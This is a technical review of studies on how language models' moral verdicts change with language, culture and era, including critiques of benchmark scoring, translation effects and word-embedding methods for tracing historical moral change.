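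### Early tests of multilingual models

Before prompted models became common, researchers looked for moral judgments in the vectors themselves. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, compared Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German with a method called MoralDirection:

1. Insert verbs with clearly good or bad connotations into ten questions, such as "Should I [verb]?", and average the vectors for each verb.
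2. Find the direction along which the verbs' vectors differ most. Because only the verb changes, this direction should mostly separate good from bad.
3. Score a new phrase by its position along that direction, from about −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good).

A multilingual model's scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.86 in English and Chinese, 0.81 in German, 0.77 in Arabic and 0.74 in Czech. All five figures use the same Mechanical Turk ratings, so the Arabic and Czech figures don't measure agreement with Arabic or Czech speakers.

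Hämmerl and colleagues also compared the multilingual model with separate models for each language. German and English scores correlated at 0.95 in the multilingual model but 0.89 between the separate models. For Chinese and English, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.91. Training on several languages together may therefore have made the German and Chinese scores more similar to the English ones.

Arabic and Czech showed the opposite pattern. Their scores correlated at 0.78 in the multilingual model and 0.89 between the separate models. These two languages also had the least text in the multilingual model's training data, so the apparent moral difference between them was probably due at least in part to poor training. The models also relied heavily on individual words and often handled negation incorrectly. The differences between languages didn't necessarily match differences between people.

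### Thirteen models in six languages

In the 2026 revision of their study, Farid and colleagues tried to separate the effect of language from that of the labels' origin. Besides translating ETHICS, they translated CMoralEval, a benchmark that Chinese annotators wrote and labelled, into the other five languages. They also used UniMoral, which has separate labels from speakers of each language. The table shows weighted F1 averaged over the 13 models, calculated from the scores for each model.

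| Language of the test | ETHICS commonsense (English labels) | CMoralEval (Chinese labels) | UniMoral (each language's own labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Russian | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Chinese | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Arabic | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

The ETHICS commonsense averages combine very different results from individual models. Gemma4-E4B scored at least 0.94 in all six languages, so its verdicts on these scenarios hardly depended on the language. OLMo-2-32B, trained mainly on English text, scored 0.98 in English and 0.13 in Hindi. The lower averages therefore come more from some models' very poor results than from a general tendency for verdicts to change in translation.

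Farid and colleagues were surprised that Russian scored highest on the Chinese benchmark, with a weighted F1 of 0.51, but English is slightly ahead in their scores for individual models. More importantly, hardly any model could do this task. Guessing between two equally common labels gives a score of about 0.5. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model across all the tests, scored 0.41 in English and 0.60 in Hindi, while the much smaller Gemma4-E2B scored 0.82 in English.

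One possible reason the scores are so close to guessing is how Farid and colleagues adapted the benchmark. They turned multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no questions by pairing each situation with a right or wrong answer. But a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question may still be permissible, and only worse than the best option. Whatever the cause, such scores can't show that models understand Chinese morality better in Russian.

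### Why the Hindi score is so low

The UniMoral result looks like stronger evidence, because a model answering in Hindi should match Hindi speakers, but translation errors could still lower the scores. Kumar and Jurgens (2025), who built UniMoral, report in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* that they prepared the scenarios in English, used machine translation for the other languages, and had people check the translations, so only the labels are native. Farid and colleagues argue that the gap between 0.75 in English and 0.32 in Hindi can't come mainly from translation, but their argument relies on describing the scenarios as native too.

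The dilemmas are the same in every language, so harder scenarios can't explain the gap. The labels could be noisier in some languages, because each comes from only three people. If a share *p* of speakers prefers one of the two actions, the majority of three people will choose it with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If every dilemma divided speakers 70 to 30, a model that always picked the more popular choice would match only about 78% of the labels. But Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.79 on the Hindi labels, slightly above its 0.77 in English, so noisy labels can't account for an average of 0.32.

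Llama-3.3-70B also did about as well in Hindi (0.70) as in English (0.72). The other 11 models scored between 0.13 and 0.35 in Hindi. A program that always chose the first action would score about 0.33 if the two choices were equally common, so most of these models did no better than that.

Poor Hindi can explain some of these scores, but not all of them. Gemma4-26B scored 0.93 in Hindi and 0.98 in Arabic on the commonsense part of ETHICS, so it can evidently read both languages. Yet it scored only 0.13 in each on UniMoral. To score 0.13 on a choice between two actions, it would have to choose the less popular action nearly every time or give answers that the scoring program couldn't use. It also scored only 0.13 in Hindi and 0.11 in Arabic on the part of ETHICS about duties, so its very low scores aren't limited to UniMoral.

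Unusable answers are the more plausible explanation. Models had to return their decision in a strict computer-readable format, and Farid and colleagues show a Hindi example from which the program could not extract a decision. Counting these failures in each language would show how much of the gap they cause.

The models' choices also changed less than one would expect from their scores. On UniMoral, which was tested in English, Spanish and Russian, their answers differed between any two languages on only 9% to 13% of the dilemmas. If the labels had been identical, changing 13% of the answers could lower accuracy by at most 13 points, but the average score was 18 points lower in Russian than in English. The scores are weighted F1 rather than accuracy, so the comparison is rough, but part of the gap probably comes from different labels or unusable answers.

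### Do verdicts change more than reasoning?

Farid and colleagues conclude that changing the language alters models' verdicts more than the reasoning behind them. They had Llama-3.3-70B rate how much Qwen3.5-27B's explanations for its answers relied on each of ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, had the largest share in five languages, from 38% to 56%. In Hindi, the largest share was for deontology, which judges actions by rules and duties. An expert also rated 40 explanations, half of them in Hindi, and the ratings were close to Llama-3.3-70B's.

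This is weak support for the conclusion, because changes in verdicts and changes in theories aren't measured on a common scale. Models gave different verdicts in English and Spanish on 18% of the items translated from English, but the study doesn't show whether that is a larger change than a ten-point change in the share of utilitarianism. The figure for verdicts also combines all 13 models, while the analysis of reasoning covers only the model with the best average score.

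The prompts probably made the explanations more alike too. For several parts of ETHICS, the prompts specified which theory to apply. One Hindi prompt, for example, assigned the model the role of an expert in utilitarian ethics. If the prompts specify the same theory in every language, the explanations will tend to use it too.

Broad theories can also hide differences that matter for a verdict. In one example, someone stops exercising with a trainer who is taking a break after overworking. In Arabic, the model rejected this as an excuse because the trainer could no longer work effectively. In Russian, it accepted the excuse because the break might show that the trainer was ineffective. The two explanations use nearly the same consideration, the trainer's effectiveness, to support opposite verdicts, so similar explanations don't show that the model reached its verdicts in a similar way.

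### The language of the story and the language of the reasoning

When a researcher translates both the story and the instructions, either could change the verdict. Li and colleagues varied them separately in January 2026, using 847 posts from AITA and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from CMoralEval. Nine models that write out their reasoning judged each story four times, once for each combination of story language and reasoning language (English or Chinese). For three of the models, the table shows the percentage of AITA posts in which the model blamed the poster. The forum's users blamed the poster in 53.6% of the posts.

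| Model | English story, English reasoning | English story, Chinese reasoning | Chinese story, English reasoning | Chinese story, Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | 54.9 | 33.7 | 57.4 | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4 | 30.3 | 37.5 | 31.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7 | 40.0 | 43.4 | 44.8 |

Let *Y*(story, reasoning) be the blame rate in one condition, with E for English and C for Chinese. The two effects are

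input effect = ½ (|*Y*(C, E) − *Y*(E, E)| + |*Y*(C, C) − *Y*(E, C)|)

reasoning effect = ½ (|*Y*(E, C) − *Y*(E, E)| + |*Y*(C, C) − *Y*(C, E)|).

For Ernie, changing the story's language moved the blame rate by 2.5 and 2.8 points, while changing the reasoning language moved it by 21.2 and 26.5 points.

Across the nine models, Li and colleagues report an average reasoning effect of 7.16 points and an average input effect of 3.46 points on AITA, compared with 6.88 and 3.34 on the Chinese dilemmas. They conclude that the reasoning language matters about twice as much as the input language. However, applying the same formula to the blame rates they list for each model gives averages of 11.3 and 7.2 points on AITA, and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese dilemmas. The reasoning language still has the larger effect on both datasets, but the ratio is uncertain.

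Translation quality doesn't seem to explain the pattern. When Li and colleagues replaced the AITA translations with Google Translate's, the effects for eight models were 7.79 points for reasoning and 3.35 for input.

These figures describe changes in overall severity, which can be small even when many individual verdicts change, because switches from blame to innocence can offset switches the other way. Changing only the story's language reversed an average of 18.3% of the verdicts on AITA, and changing only the reasoning language reversed 17.8%. On the Chinese dilemmas, the rates were 16.1% for the story's language and 13.1% for the reasoning language.

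The reasoning language affected the blame rate more than the story's language did, because the verdicts it changed more often moved in the same direction. Among AITA verdicts that differed between English and Chinese reasoning, 68% went from blame in English to innocence in Chinese. But the story's language matters at least as much for predicting whether the verdict on a particular story will change.

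Some of these reversals may have little to do with language. Rewording a scenario in English can also change the verdict, as happened with the retold conflicts. The experiment didn't test the models on English paraphrases, so it isn't clear how many of the roughly 18% of verdicts that changed in translation would also have changed with a paraphrase.

### What the reasoning instruction changed

Li and colleagues tried to set the reasoning language by telling the model that it was a "native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese" or the English equivalent. This instruction specifies an identity as well as a language, and the models didn't always reason in the language they were told to use. When the Chinese dilemmas were presented in Chinese, Ernie never reasoned in English. Yet it blamed the author 43.6% of the time when told to reason in English and 31.5% when told to reason in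 Chinese. The language of its reasoning can't explain that difference, but the identity in the instruction might.

Among the six models that complied more than 90% of the time, the reasoning effect was 5.17 points, about 1.5 times the input effect of 3.54 points. Li and colleagues also asked three models to answer in Chinese but apply the same moral standards as in English. This reduced the number of changed verdicts by 12% to 33%. The size of the reduction is very uncertain because there were only 30 stories, but some verdicts clearly still differed between the languages. Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long in characters. Chinese needs fewer characters for the same content, but shorter deliberation could still have contributed to the milder verdicts.

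The same experiment supports a limited version of Farid and colleagues' conclusion better than the ethical theories do. Li and colleagues had five models rate how strongly each story involved concerns such as harm, loyalty and authority, then estimated how much each concern influenced the verdicts under each condition. The ranking of the concerns stayed similar across languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, but overall severity changed. The models seem to have weighted the concerns similarly in each language, while the amount of wrongdoing needed for a verdict of blame differed.

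Part of the loss in accuracy after translation may come from a shifted threshold, which a researcher could correct with some labelled examples in the new language. But models both judged the stories and rated their moral content. Their ratings of purity also agreed poorly with one another, so the evidence is better for harm than for purity.

### Whose label should a translated scenario have?

Even a perfect translation doesn't settle which verdict is correct. In one AITA post, a woman tells her sister and brother-in-law, who have lost their apartment and are staying with her, not to shower together. When the story and the reasoning were both in English, a model judged her at fault for restricting guests under stress. In Chinese, it judged in her favor on the grounds that homeowners can set rules and shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese families.

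The Chinese verdict would be wrong if the task were to predict the judgments of AITA's users, but might be correct for Chinese readers. No Chinese readers judged the post, so the verdict could also be a stereotype. The language of a question is a poor guide to whose norms apply, because someone may ask in Chinese about a family in Ohio.

Farid and colleagues looked for a link between models' choices on UniMoral and the moral values of the people who labelled it. How much those people cared about preventing harm didn't predict the models' choices in any language. But the models were choosing between two actions, and people's concern about harm gives no reason to expect the first over the second unless the first was usually the more caring one.

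Human verdicts can depend on language too. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which bilingual people judged dilemmas differently in a foreign language, often becoming more willing to accept harm for a greater benefit. So a change in a model's verdict after translation is not always an error. To tell whether it is, researchers need judgments from people who read the scenario in the new language, and enough of them to distinguish a real difference in opinion from chance.

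## Do models trained on Western labels predict judgments made elsewhere?

Testing whether a model trained on Western judgments can predict those made elsewhere requires labels from another society, and preferably an experiment that varies the origin of the labels and the language separately. Jinnai (2024), in *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?*, ran such an experiment with Japanese and English data, but the results are much less clear-cut than the paper's conclusion suggests.

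### Crossing the labels with the language

The Japanese data come from JCommonsenseMorality (JCM), which Masashi Takeshita and colleagues published in 2023 as a counterpart to the short scenarios in ETHICS. Crowdworkers in Japan supplied its 19,963 sentences, which come in pairs that differ by a few words. In one pair, giving a baby medicine is acceptable and giving a baby alcohol is not. In another, washing before getting into a public bath is acceptable, but getting in covered in soap bubbles is not.

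Jinnai machine-translated JCM into English and ETHICS into Japanese. With the originals, these translations made four training sets. Jinnai then trained three Japanese language models, using about 14,000 examples from a single set in each training run. The method was direct preference optimization, which makes the correct answer more probable and the wrong answer less probable. Jinnai tested the models on JCM in Japanese and on 2,000 short ETHICS scenarios in English. The table shows their accuracy.

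| Training data | CALM2, JCM test | CALM2, ETHICS test | llm-jp, JCM test | llm-jp, ETHICS test | Swallow, JCM test | Swallow, ETHICS test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (three examples in the prompt) | 0.556 | 0.754 | 0.429 | 0.309 | 0.568 | 0.589 |
| JCM in Japanese | 0.784 | 0.466 | 0.758 | 0.398 | 0.781 | 0.788 |
| JCM in English | 0.677 | 0.767 | 0.703 | 0.370 | 0.763 | 0.687 |
| ETHICS in Japanese | 0.491 | 0.775 | 0.632 | 0.402 | 0.755 | 0.670 |
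| ETHICS in English | 0.534 | 0.783 | 0.670 | 0.409 | 0.708 | 0.661 |

On the Japanese test, CALM2's accuracy was 0.784 after training on Japanese labels in Japanese, 0.677 after training on the same labels in English, and only 0.491 after training on ETHICS in Japanese. About 54% of JCM's training sentences are labeled acceptable, so a program that called everything acceptable would probably have scored higher than 0.491. Jinnai concludes that transfer between cultures may be harder than transfer between languages.

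### Is culture harder to transfer than language?

On the JCM test, switching the training dataset raised the three models' average score more than switching its language did. Moving from ETHICS to JCM added 14.8 points when both were in Japanese and 7.7 when both were in English, an average of 11.3. Moving from English to Japanese training text added 6.0 points with JCM but lowered the score by 1.1 with ETHICS, an average gain of 2.4.

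But much of this comes from CALM2. Using JCM instead of ETHICS added 22 points for CALM2, 8 for llm-jp and 4 for Swallow. Swallow scored 0.763 after training on Japanese labels in English and 0.755 after training on Western labels in Japanese, a difference that could easily be due to chance on a test of about 4,000 sentences.

On the ETHICS test, CALM2 scored 0.767 after training on JCM in English, nearly as high as after training on ETHICS itself. If culture were the main obstacle, the pattern should have reversed here, with Japanese labels leading to clearly lower scores. CALM2 scored only 0.466 after training on JCM in Japanese, but both versions of JCM have the same labels, so a difference between Japanese and Western morality can't explain the 30-point gap.

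The other two models fit the cultural explanation even less well. Llm-jp scored below 0.5 on ETHICS whatever it was trained on, even ETHICS itself. Guessing would score about 0.5, so the model probably reversed the labels or gave answers that the scoring program couldn't use. Swallow scored highest on ETHICS, 0.788, after training on JCM in Japanese, and only 0.661 after training on ETHICS in English. Jinnai suggests that Swallow can apply Japanese training to English because it builds on Llama 2, which learned mainly from English text. That might explain why training on JCM helped, but not why it helped so much more than training on ETHICS.

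On the ETHICS test, the origin of the data made an average difference of 3.7 points across the three models, and the language made a difference of 3.0. The claim that culture is harder to transfer than language therefore holds on one test but not clearly on the other.

The experiment also varies more than the annotators' country. JCM's workers came from CrowdWorks, a Japanese platform, those for ETHICS came from Mechanical Turk, and the two groups judged different sentences. A model trained on JCM has an advantage on the JCM test unrelated to Japanese values, because it has already seen the same kinds of topics and paired format. Jinnai acknowledges the difference in platform and adds that better machine translation might have improved the results for the translated sets.

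### What general chat training did

Another of Jinnai's experiments suggests that some of the accuracy gains came from learning to follow instructions. Jinnai took English questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, translated them into Japanese and had CALM2 write two replies to each. Jinnai then used a reward model, which estimates how much people would like a reply, to choose the better one. About 40% of the messages used to train the reward model were in English, about 40% in Spanish and only 0.4% in Japanese.

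Training CALM2 on these choices raised its accuracy on JCM from 0.556 to 0.721 but lowered it on ETHICS from 0.754 to 0.612. Jinnai writes in the conclusion that accuracy improved on both tests, which is wrong for ETHICS, but acknowledges the fall in the results section and suggests that CALM2 had become less fluent in English.

The choices covered general chat rather than moral verdicts, yet they improved CALM2's accuracy on JCM more than training on JCM in English did. CALM2's score on a general test of Japanese conversation also rose, from 6.1 to 6.7. So part of the gain from moral training data may come from practice at answering questions, and a low score after training on ETHICS isn't necessarily evidence of Western values.

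JCM labels "I'm addicted to gambling" as wrong. CALM2 gave the same label after training on JCM, but after the general chat training it replied that it couldn't tell without more information. It is hard to tell whether that reply reflects a difference in values or a cautious style of answering.

### Newer models on Japanese labels

General models have since come close to matching the Japanese labels without this kind of training. In *Extended Japanese Commonsense Morality Dataset with Masked Token and Label Enhancement*, Ohashi, Nakagawa and Iyatomi (2024) compared these models with RoBERTa models they had fine-tuned on JCM. They also picked out 244 test sentences that require knowledge specific to Japan. The table shows accuracy in percent.

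| Model | All 3,992 test sentences | 244 Japan-specific sentences |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on JCM | 85.0 | 77.3 |
| RoBERTa trained on the extended JCM | 86.6 | 82.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, one example in the prompt | 83.8 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, one example in the prompt | 93.8 | 83.6 |

GPT-4 Turbo, which was trained mostly on English text, matched the Japanese labels better than either model trained on them, even on the Japan-specific sentences. But its error rate on those sentences was three times its rate on the rest (16.4% compared with about 5.5%). Its errors included classifying taking sand home after losing a baseball game, a custom among Japanese high school players, as wrong, and bringing a potted plant to someone in hospital as acceptable.

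However, the RoBERTa trained on JCM was also less accurate on the Japan-specific sentences than on the others, by about 8 points, compared with about 11 points for GPT-4 Turbo. With only 244 Japan-specific sentences, this 3-point difference is too small to attribute to GPT-4 Turbo's English training. These sentences also make up only 6% of the test, so a model could misjudge many of them and still get a high overall score.

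The extended JCM has 31,184 training sentences, up from 13,975, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the new ones. Ohashi and colleagues removed the words that distinguish the two sentences in a pair and had the model fill the gap in three acceptable and three unacceptable ways. In one case, it turned a sentence about giving a 19-year-old a drink into one about giving them cigarettes. The model then labelled its own sentences, and the researchers discarded any it couldn't classify.

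RoBERTa's accuracy on the Japan-specific sentences rose by nearly 5 points after this training. Ohashi and colleagues argue that the new sentences incorporate Japanese norms, and cite the 19-year-old, who is too young to drink or smoke legally in Japan. But a 19-year-old is also too young to drink legally in the United States, so American annotators might well have given the same verdict. The extension may have helped partly by training the model on more varied sentences.

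*JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025) is a larger Japanese dataset, with 77,896 examples covering all five parts of ETHICS. GPT-4o matched 94.3% of the labels in a sample from the dataset's commonsense part. Jinnai cites 95% for GPT-4 on the short ETHICS scenarios, so the strongest models of that period did almost as well with Japanese labels as with Western ones.

That result doesn't independently confirm the earlier one, because the commonsense part of JETHICS is based on JCM and has exactly the same number of sentences. Takeshita and Rzepka also excluded examples on which the annotators were evenly split, so most of the remaining cases should be fairly clear. In one of their examples of GPT-4o's errors, the model accepted singing a children's cartoon theme at a tearful graduation. Other errors have little to do with Japan. For example, GPT-4o condemned recommending sweet and sour pork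 to someone with a shrimp allergy, which is labeled acceptable. The model may have reacted to the mention of an allergy.

GPT-4o's average over all parts of JETHICS was much lower, at 71.3%, largely because of the scoring. In the parts on justice, duty and virtue, a model gets credit only if it classifies every sentence in a group correctly. GPT-4o scored 44.5% on virtue, where the groups have five sentences and guessing would score 3.1%. If its errors were independent, that would correspond to about 85% accuracy on single sentences, since 0.85⁵ is about 0.44.

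Takeshita and Rzepka also compared Llama 3 8B with a version trained further on general Japanese text and instructions. This training raised accuracy on the commonsense part from 80.4% to 87.2%. Models may pick up Japanese norms from ordinary Japanese writing, though the improvement could also come from understanding the questions better.

### Chinese and multilingual datasets

*CMoralEval* (Yu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) covers Chinese morality, but its design makes it less useful for measuring transfer. It is based on 833 episodes of a Chinese television program about moral issues and 229 cases from newspapers and academic papers. With help from ChatGPT, annotators turned these into scenes with three possible actions: one that fits Chinese moral principles, one that violates them, and one that continues the story without a moral element. Each question has four versions, which brings the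 total to 30,388.

The correct answers depend on five principles that Yu and colleagues drew partly from Confucian tradition: goodness, filial piety, ritual, diligence and innovation. Student annotators applied them, and three experts reviewed the results. The labels therefore reflect a particular moral code, and Chinese adults might answer differently if polled.

Yu and colleagues tested 26 Chinese models, and most scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. They didn't test any models trained mainly on English, so we can't tell from the results whether Chinese training gives an advantage. The scoring method may also have lowered the scores. The researchers counted the most probable option as each model's answer, but the option without a moral element was designed to be a likely continuation of the story. A model could therefore give it the highest probability because it fit the story,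 not because it was the best thing to do.

UniMoral has labels from speakers of six languages, but its dilemmas are mostly Western. Kumar and Jurgens started with 16 scenarios from established psychological tests, including the trolley problem and a man who considers stealing a drug for his dying wife. They used a language model to write variations on these and took another 200 dilemmas from Reddit. In one scenario, a police officer named Kevin must decide whether to arrest his cousin on weak evidence. Arabic and Hindi speakers judged the dilemmas but didn't choose which ones to include.

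Kumar and Jurgens had models predict an individual annotator's choice instead of the majority's. When Llama-3.1-8B was given the annotator's self-description, its weighted F1 was 66.1 out of 100 in English, 64.1 in Hindi and 61.8 in Arabic. Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller model, scored 61.6 in English but only 46.4 in Hindi, which is worse than guessing. As Farid and colleagues also found, some models did much worse in Hindi than in English, while others did only slightly worse. Kumar and Jurgens attribute the weaker results in Arabic and Hindi partly to a lack of good training data.

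### African, Bangla and Arabic resources

Researchers have recently begun to cover more societies. *AfriNORM* (2026) tests models on scenarios about obligations and permissions in African cultures, with wrong answers designed to be tempting. *BanglaSocialBench* (2026) describes an earlier dataset, BengaliMoralBench, which tests moral reasoning in Bangla on locally relevant topics. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) introduces ArabPref, a preference dataset for training models to respond in culturally appropriate ways.

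Researchers can use these resources to find a model's mistakes about local norms. To show that Western labels caused the mistakes, they would also need to train a similar model on local labels and compare the two, as Jinnai did.

Local labels can also hide disagreement. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports that people agreed least when they judged scenarios from their own country, perhaps because people see familiar norms as more negotiable. A model could predict the majority's choice but not how divided people were, and a benchmark with one correct answer per scenario would not detect that error.

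### When the question names a country

Delphi, which was trained on mostly American labels, gave mixed results when a question specified another country. Jiang and colleagues found that it classified greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, and they considered both answers correct. But it also classified the greeting as okay in Qatar, where it can be inappropriate, and eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people consider it unclean.

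Jinnai cites another error noticed by Takeshita and colleagues, in which Delphi called the same greeting normal in Japan, where people usually consider it impolite. Delphi therefore got two of the six examples right. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate a point, so we can't calculate an error rate from them. But the examples do show that Delphi can sometimes adjust its verdict to a country, probably using knowledge from its general pre-training, though it often defaults to American norms.

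### Predicting national surveys

Surveys allow a much larger test of the same ability. The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries how justifiable they consider behaviour such as divorce, bribery or political violence, on a scale from "never" to "always". A researcher can ask a model to estimate the average answer in each country and compare its estimates with the survey results.

Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, did this with GPT-2 and GPT-3. They completed a phrase such as "In [country] getting a divorce is" with a positive or a negative judgment and calculated

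score = log [*P*(positive ending) / *P*(negative ending)],

where *P* is the probability that the model assigns to the ending. They averaged the score over five pairs of endings, such as "right" and "wrong". GPT-3's scores correlated with the survey answers at 0.41. A multiple-choice version of the test gave 0.35. Without a country in the prompt, GPT-3's scores correlated at 0.85 with moral ratings from English speakers.

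The predictions were better for rich Western countries than for other countries. GPT-3 also overestimated how acceptable people there consider wife-beating, political violence, abortion and suicide. Training a model on the survey answers improved its predictions across countries but made it worse at predicting the English speakers' ratings.

Later models have much higher correlations. Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025), in *EvalMORAAL*, tested 20 models on 19 issues in 55 countries. They told each model to recall a country's norms, reason about them and give a score. The best, Claude 3 Opus, reached a correlation of 0.90. The models averaged 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for non-Western ones.

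The 0.90 correlation is less impressive than it seems, because it combines differences between countries with differences between issues. People almost everywhere consider theft less justifiable than divorce. A program that predicted each issue's worldwide average for every country would have a correlation equal to the square root of the share of variance that lies between issues. If that share were 80%, the program's correlation would be 0.89.

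The gap between regions is also hard to interpret. If a model's errors are independent of the true answers, its correlation with them is

*r* = *s* / √(*s*² + *e*²),

where *s* is the spread of the true answers and *e* is the typical size of the errors. Suppose *e* is 0.3 everywhere on a scale from −1 to 1. With a spread of 0.43, the correlation is 0.82, and with a spread of 0.23 it is 0.61. The model would appear much worse in the second region although its errors were no larger. This could happen where most people condemn divorce and casual sex as well as theft, so that answers vary less between issues. Mohammadi and colleagues don't report the size of the errors by region, which would show how much of the gap this explains.

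They also counted refusals and "don't know" answers as neutral. If 20% of people refuse to answer a question about homosexuality and the others average −0.9, the national score becomes −0.72. A model that correctly predicted −0.9 would appear wrong, especially in countries where many people avoid sensitive questions.

Strimling, Krueger and Karlsson (2024), in *GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality*, standardized the answers to each issue across countries to avoid mixing issues. This removes the easy part of the task, predicting that people condemn theft more than divorce. For 18 issues in 63 countries, GPT-4's estimates correlated with the surveys at only 0.47. The correlation varied greatly with the kind of issue, as the table shows.

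| Issues | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Personal and sexual (such as divorce, abortion and homosexuality) | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Violent and dishonest (such as bribery, theft and wife-beating) | 0.30 | −0.16 |

The abstract gives the last figure as 0.16, but the main text reports a negative correlation, with a confidence interval from −0.29 to −0.03. A narrow range of opinion can weaken a correlation but wouldn't normally reverse it, so GPT-4 seems to have erred systematically about poorer countries.

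Strimling and colleagues traced the error to GPT-4 placing countries on a single scale from liberal to conservative. It estimated that countries less tolerant of divorce and homosexuality were more tolerant of violence and dishonesty, with a correlation of −0.86 between the two sets of national averages. In the surveys, the correlation was 0.14 and not statistically significant. GPT-3's overestimates of tolerance for wife-beating and political violence outside the rich West fit the same stereotype.

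These GPT-4 estimates date from October 2023. Mohammadi and colleagues tested several later models and found higher correlations, but they didn't standardize the issues, so the results don't show whether those models still made this mistake.

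## Do classifiers work on the texts and norms of other eras?

Researchers found GPT-4's mistakes about poorer countries using surveys of people there, but no such surveys exist for most of the past. Gallup's opinion polls began in 1935, so evidence about the morals of earlier periods has to come from what people wrote and did, and only part of that record survives.

### Judging the past and recovering its norms

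Suppose a memoir from 1850 describes a schoolmaster who canes a boy for lying. A classifier could have two tasks here. The first is to predict whether people today would condemn the caning. Living annotators can label the passage, so this is an ordinary test of transfer to a new kind of text.

Or the classifier could predict whether the schoolmaster's contemporaries would have condemned him. This requires labels from people living in 1850, which no annotator today can supply. A historian can make an informed estimate, but only as an outsider to that community. A classifier that applies today's norms to old texts perfectly could still fail to predict contemporaries' judgments wherever norms have changed. Some tests that use old material measure only how well a classifier applies today's norms. MORABLES, for example, replaced outdated morals with modern ones.

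Researchers who attempt the second task therefore rely on substitutes for labels, such as word associations in old books, politicians' recorded positions or early polls.

### A moral score for each decade

The oldest of these methods uses word embeddings, which are vectors that a program learns from the words that tend to appear near each other. Words used in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, used embeddings from each decade between 1800 and 1999 to trace the moral associations of English words. For "slavery", the method works as follows:

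1. Take word vectors trained only on books from one decade. The full collection, from Google Books, contains about 850 billion words and other text units.
2. Rotate each decade's vectors so that they line up with those of the other decades. Otherwise a word's position in 1810 and its position in 1910 would not be comparable.
3. Take the virtue words and the vice words from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a 2009 list that psychologists compiled. Average the vectors of each group to get a virtue centre and a vice centre for the decade.
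4. Measure the distance from "slavery" to each centre and convert the two distances into a probability.
5. Repeat for every decade and plot the results.

If *d*₊ is the distance to the virtue centre and *d*₋ the distance to the vice centre, the probability that the word is morally positive is

*p*₊ = e^(−*d*₊) / (e^(−*d*₊) + e^(−*d*₋)),

and the logarithm of the odds is simply *d*₋ − *d*₊. With invented distances of 2.1 to virtue and 1.9 to vice, the log odds are −0.2 and *p*₊ is 0.45. If the distances later become 2.5 and 1.5, *p*₊ falls to 0.27. The same calculation with other word lists shows whether a word is morally relevant at all, and which of ten categories, such as care or betrayal, it is closest to.

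At the start of the nineteenth century, "slavery" was near the border between virtue and vice. It then moved steadily toward vice, with a drop around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War. "Democracy" became more positive, and in modern books it is associated mainly with fairness. Both trends fit what historians would expect, but two well-chosen examples can't show how often the method is right.

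### Modern yardsticks for old words

Xie and colleagues checked the method in three ways. First, they removed each dictionary word in turn and classified it using the others. Averaged over all the decades, the method correctly identified words as virtues or vices 89% of the time and chose the right one of the ten categories 64% of the time. Even in old books, therefore, virtue words were used in reasonably similar ways to one another, as were vice words. But the dictionary supplied the correct answers, so if Victorians admired a quality that it lists as a vice, the method would be marked wrong for classifying that quality as a virtue.

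They also compared the scores with modern ratings of how pleasant people find about 12,000 words. The correlation was 0.43, so the ratings account for about 18% of the variation in the scores. It was 0.38 with a smaller collection of American texts. Pleasantness is a loose proxy for morality, since a word like "dessert" is pleasant but morally neutral. The third check used a 2013 survey in which people in 40 countries judged eight topics, such as abortion. Scores from books of the 1990s roughly followed the survey, but eight topics are too few for a firm conclusion.

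All three checks rely on human judgments from the twenty-first century, so they can show that the method works on recent English but not that a score for 1820 matches what people thought in 1820. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for their list of the words that changed most. Some entries are puzzling. For example, "behavior" is among the ten words that moved fastest toward vice, yet its closest category changed from harm to authority, which is a virtue.

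Changes in meaning cause another problem. The word "gay" came to denote homosexuality only in the 1930s, so its rising moral relevance shows that the word gained a new meaning, and is weak evidence of whether opinions of homosexuality changed. Even when a word's meaning is stable, the score measures its association with other words, so a wave of abolitionist books could move "slavery" closer to words for cruelty before most people had changed their minds.

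### Tracing a change to its source

A related method tries to find which texts are responsible for a shift. In *An unsupervised framework for tracing textual sources of moral change* (Ramezani, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), the target is usually a person or an organization instead of a practice. The program scores every article that mentions the person, using the same virtue and vice centres, and looks for a date when the average score shifts. It then estimates how much of each article concerns each topic, and recalculates the later average while giving less weight to articles on one topic at a time. For each topic it computes

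Δ*S* = |average after the shift, without the topic − average before the shift|.

The topic with the smallest Δ*S* is the most likely source of the change, because removing it brings the score closest to its old level. One example uses *New York Times* articles about Bill Clinton from December 1997 to March 1998, when the Lewinsky scandal broke.

Ramezani and colleagues tested the moral scores on 53 names and hashtags from the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which has human labels. When the program was given the topic of each tweet, its estimates of whether people mentioned a name positively or negatively had a correlation of 0.81 with the labels, compared with 0.64 without the topic. Its estimates of whether a mention was morally relevant at all had a correlation of only 0.31.

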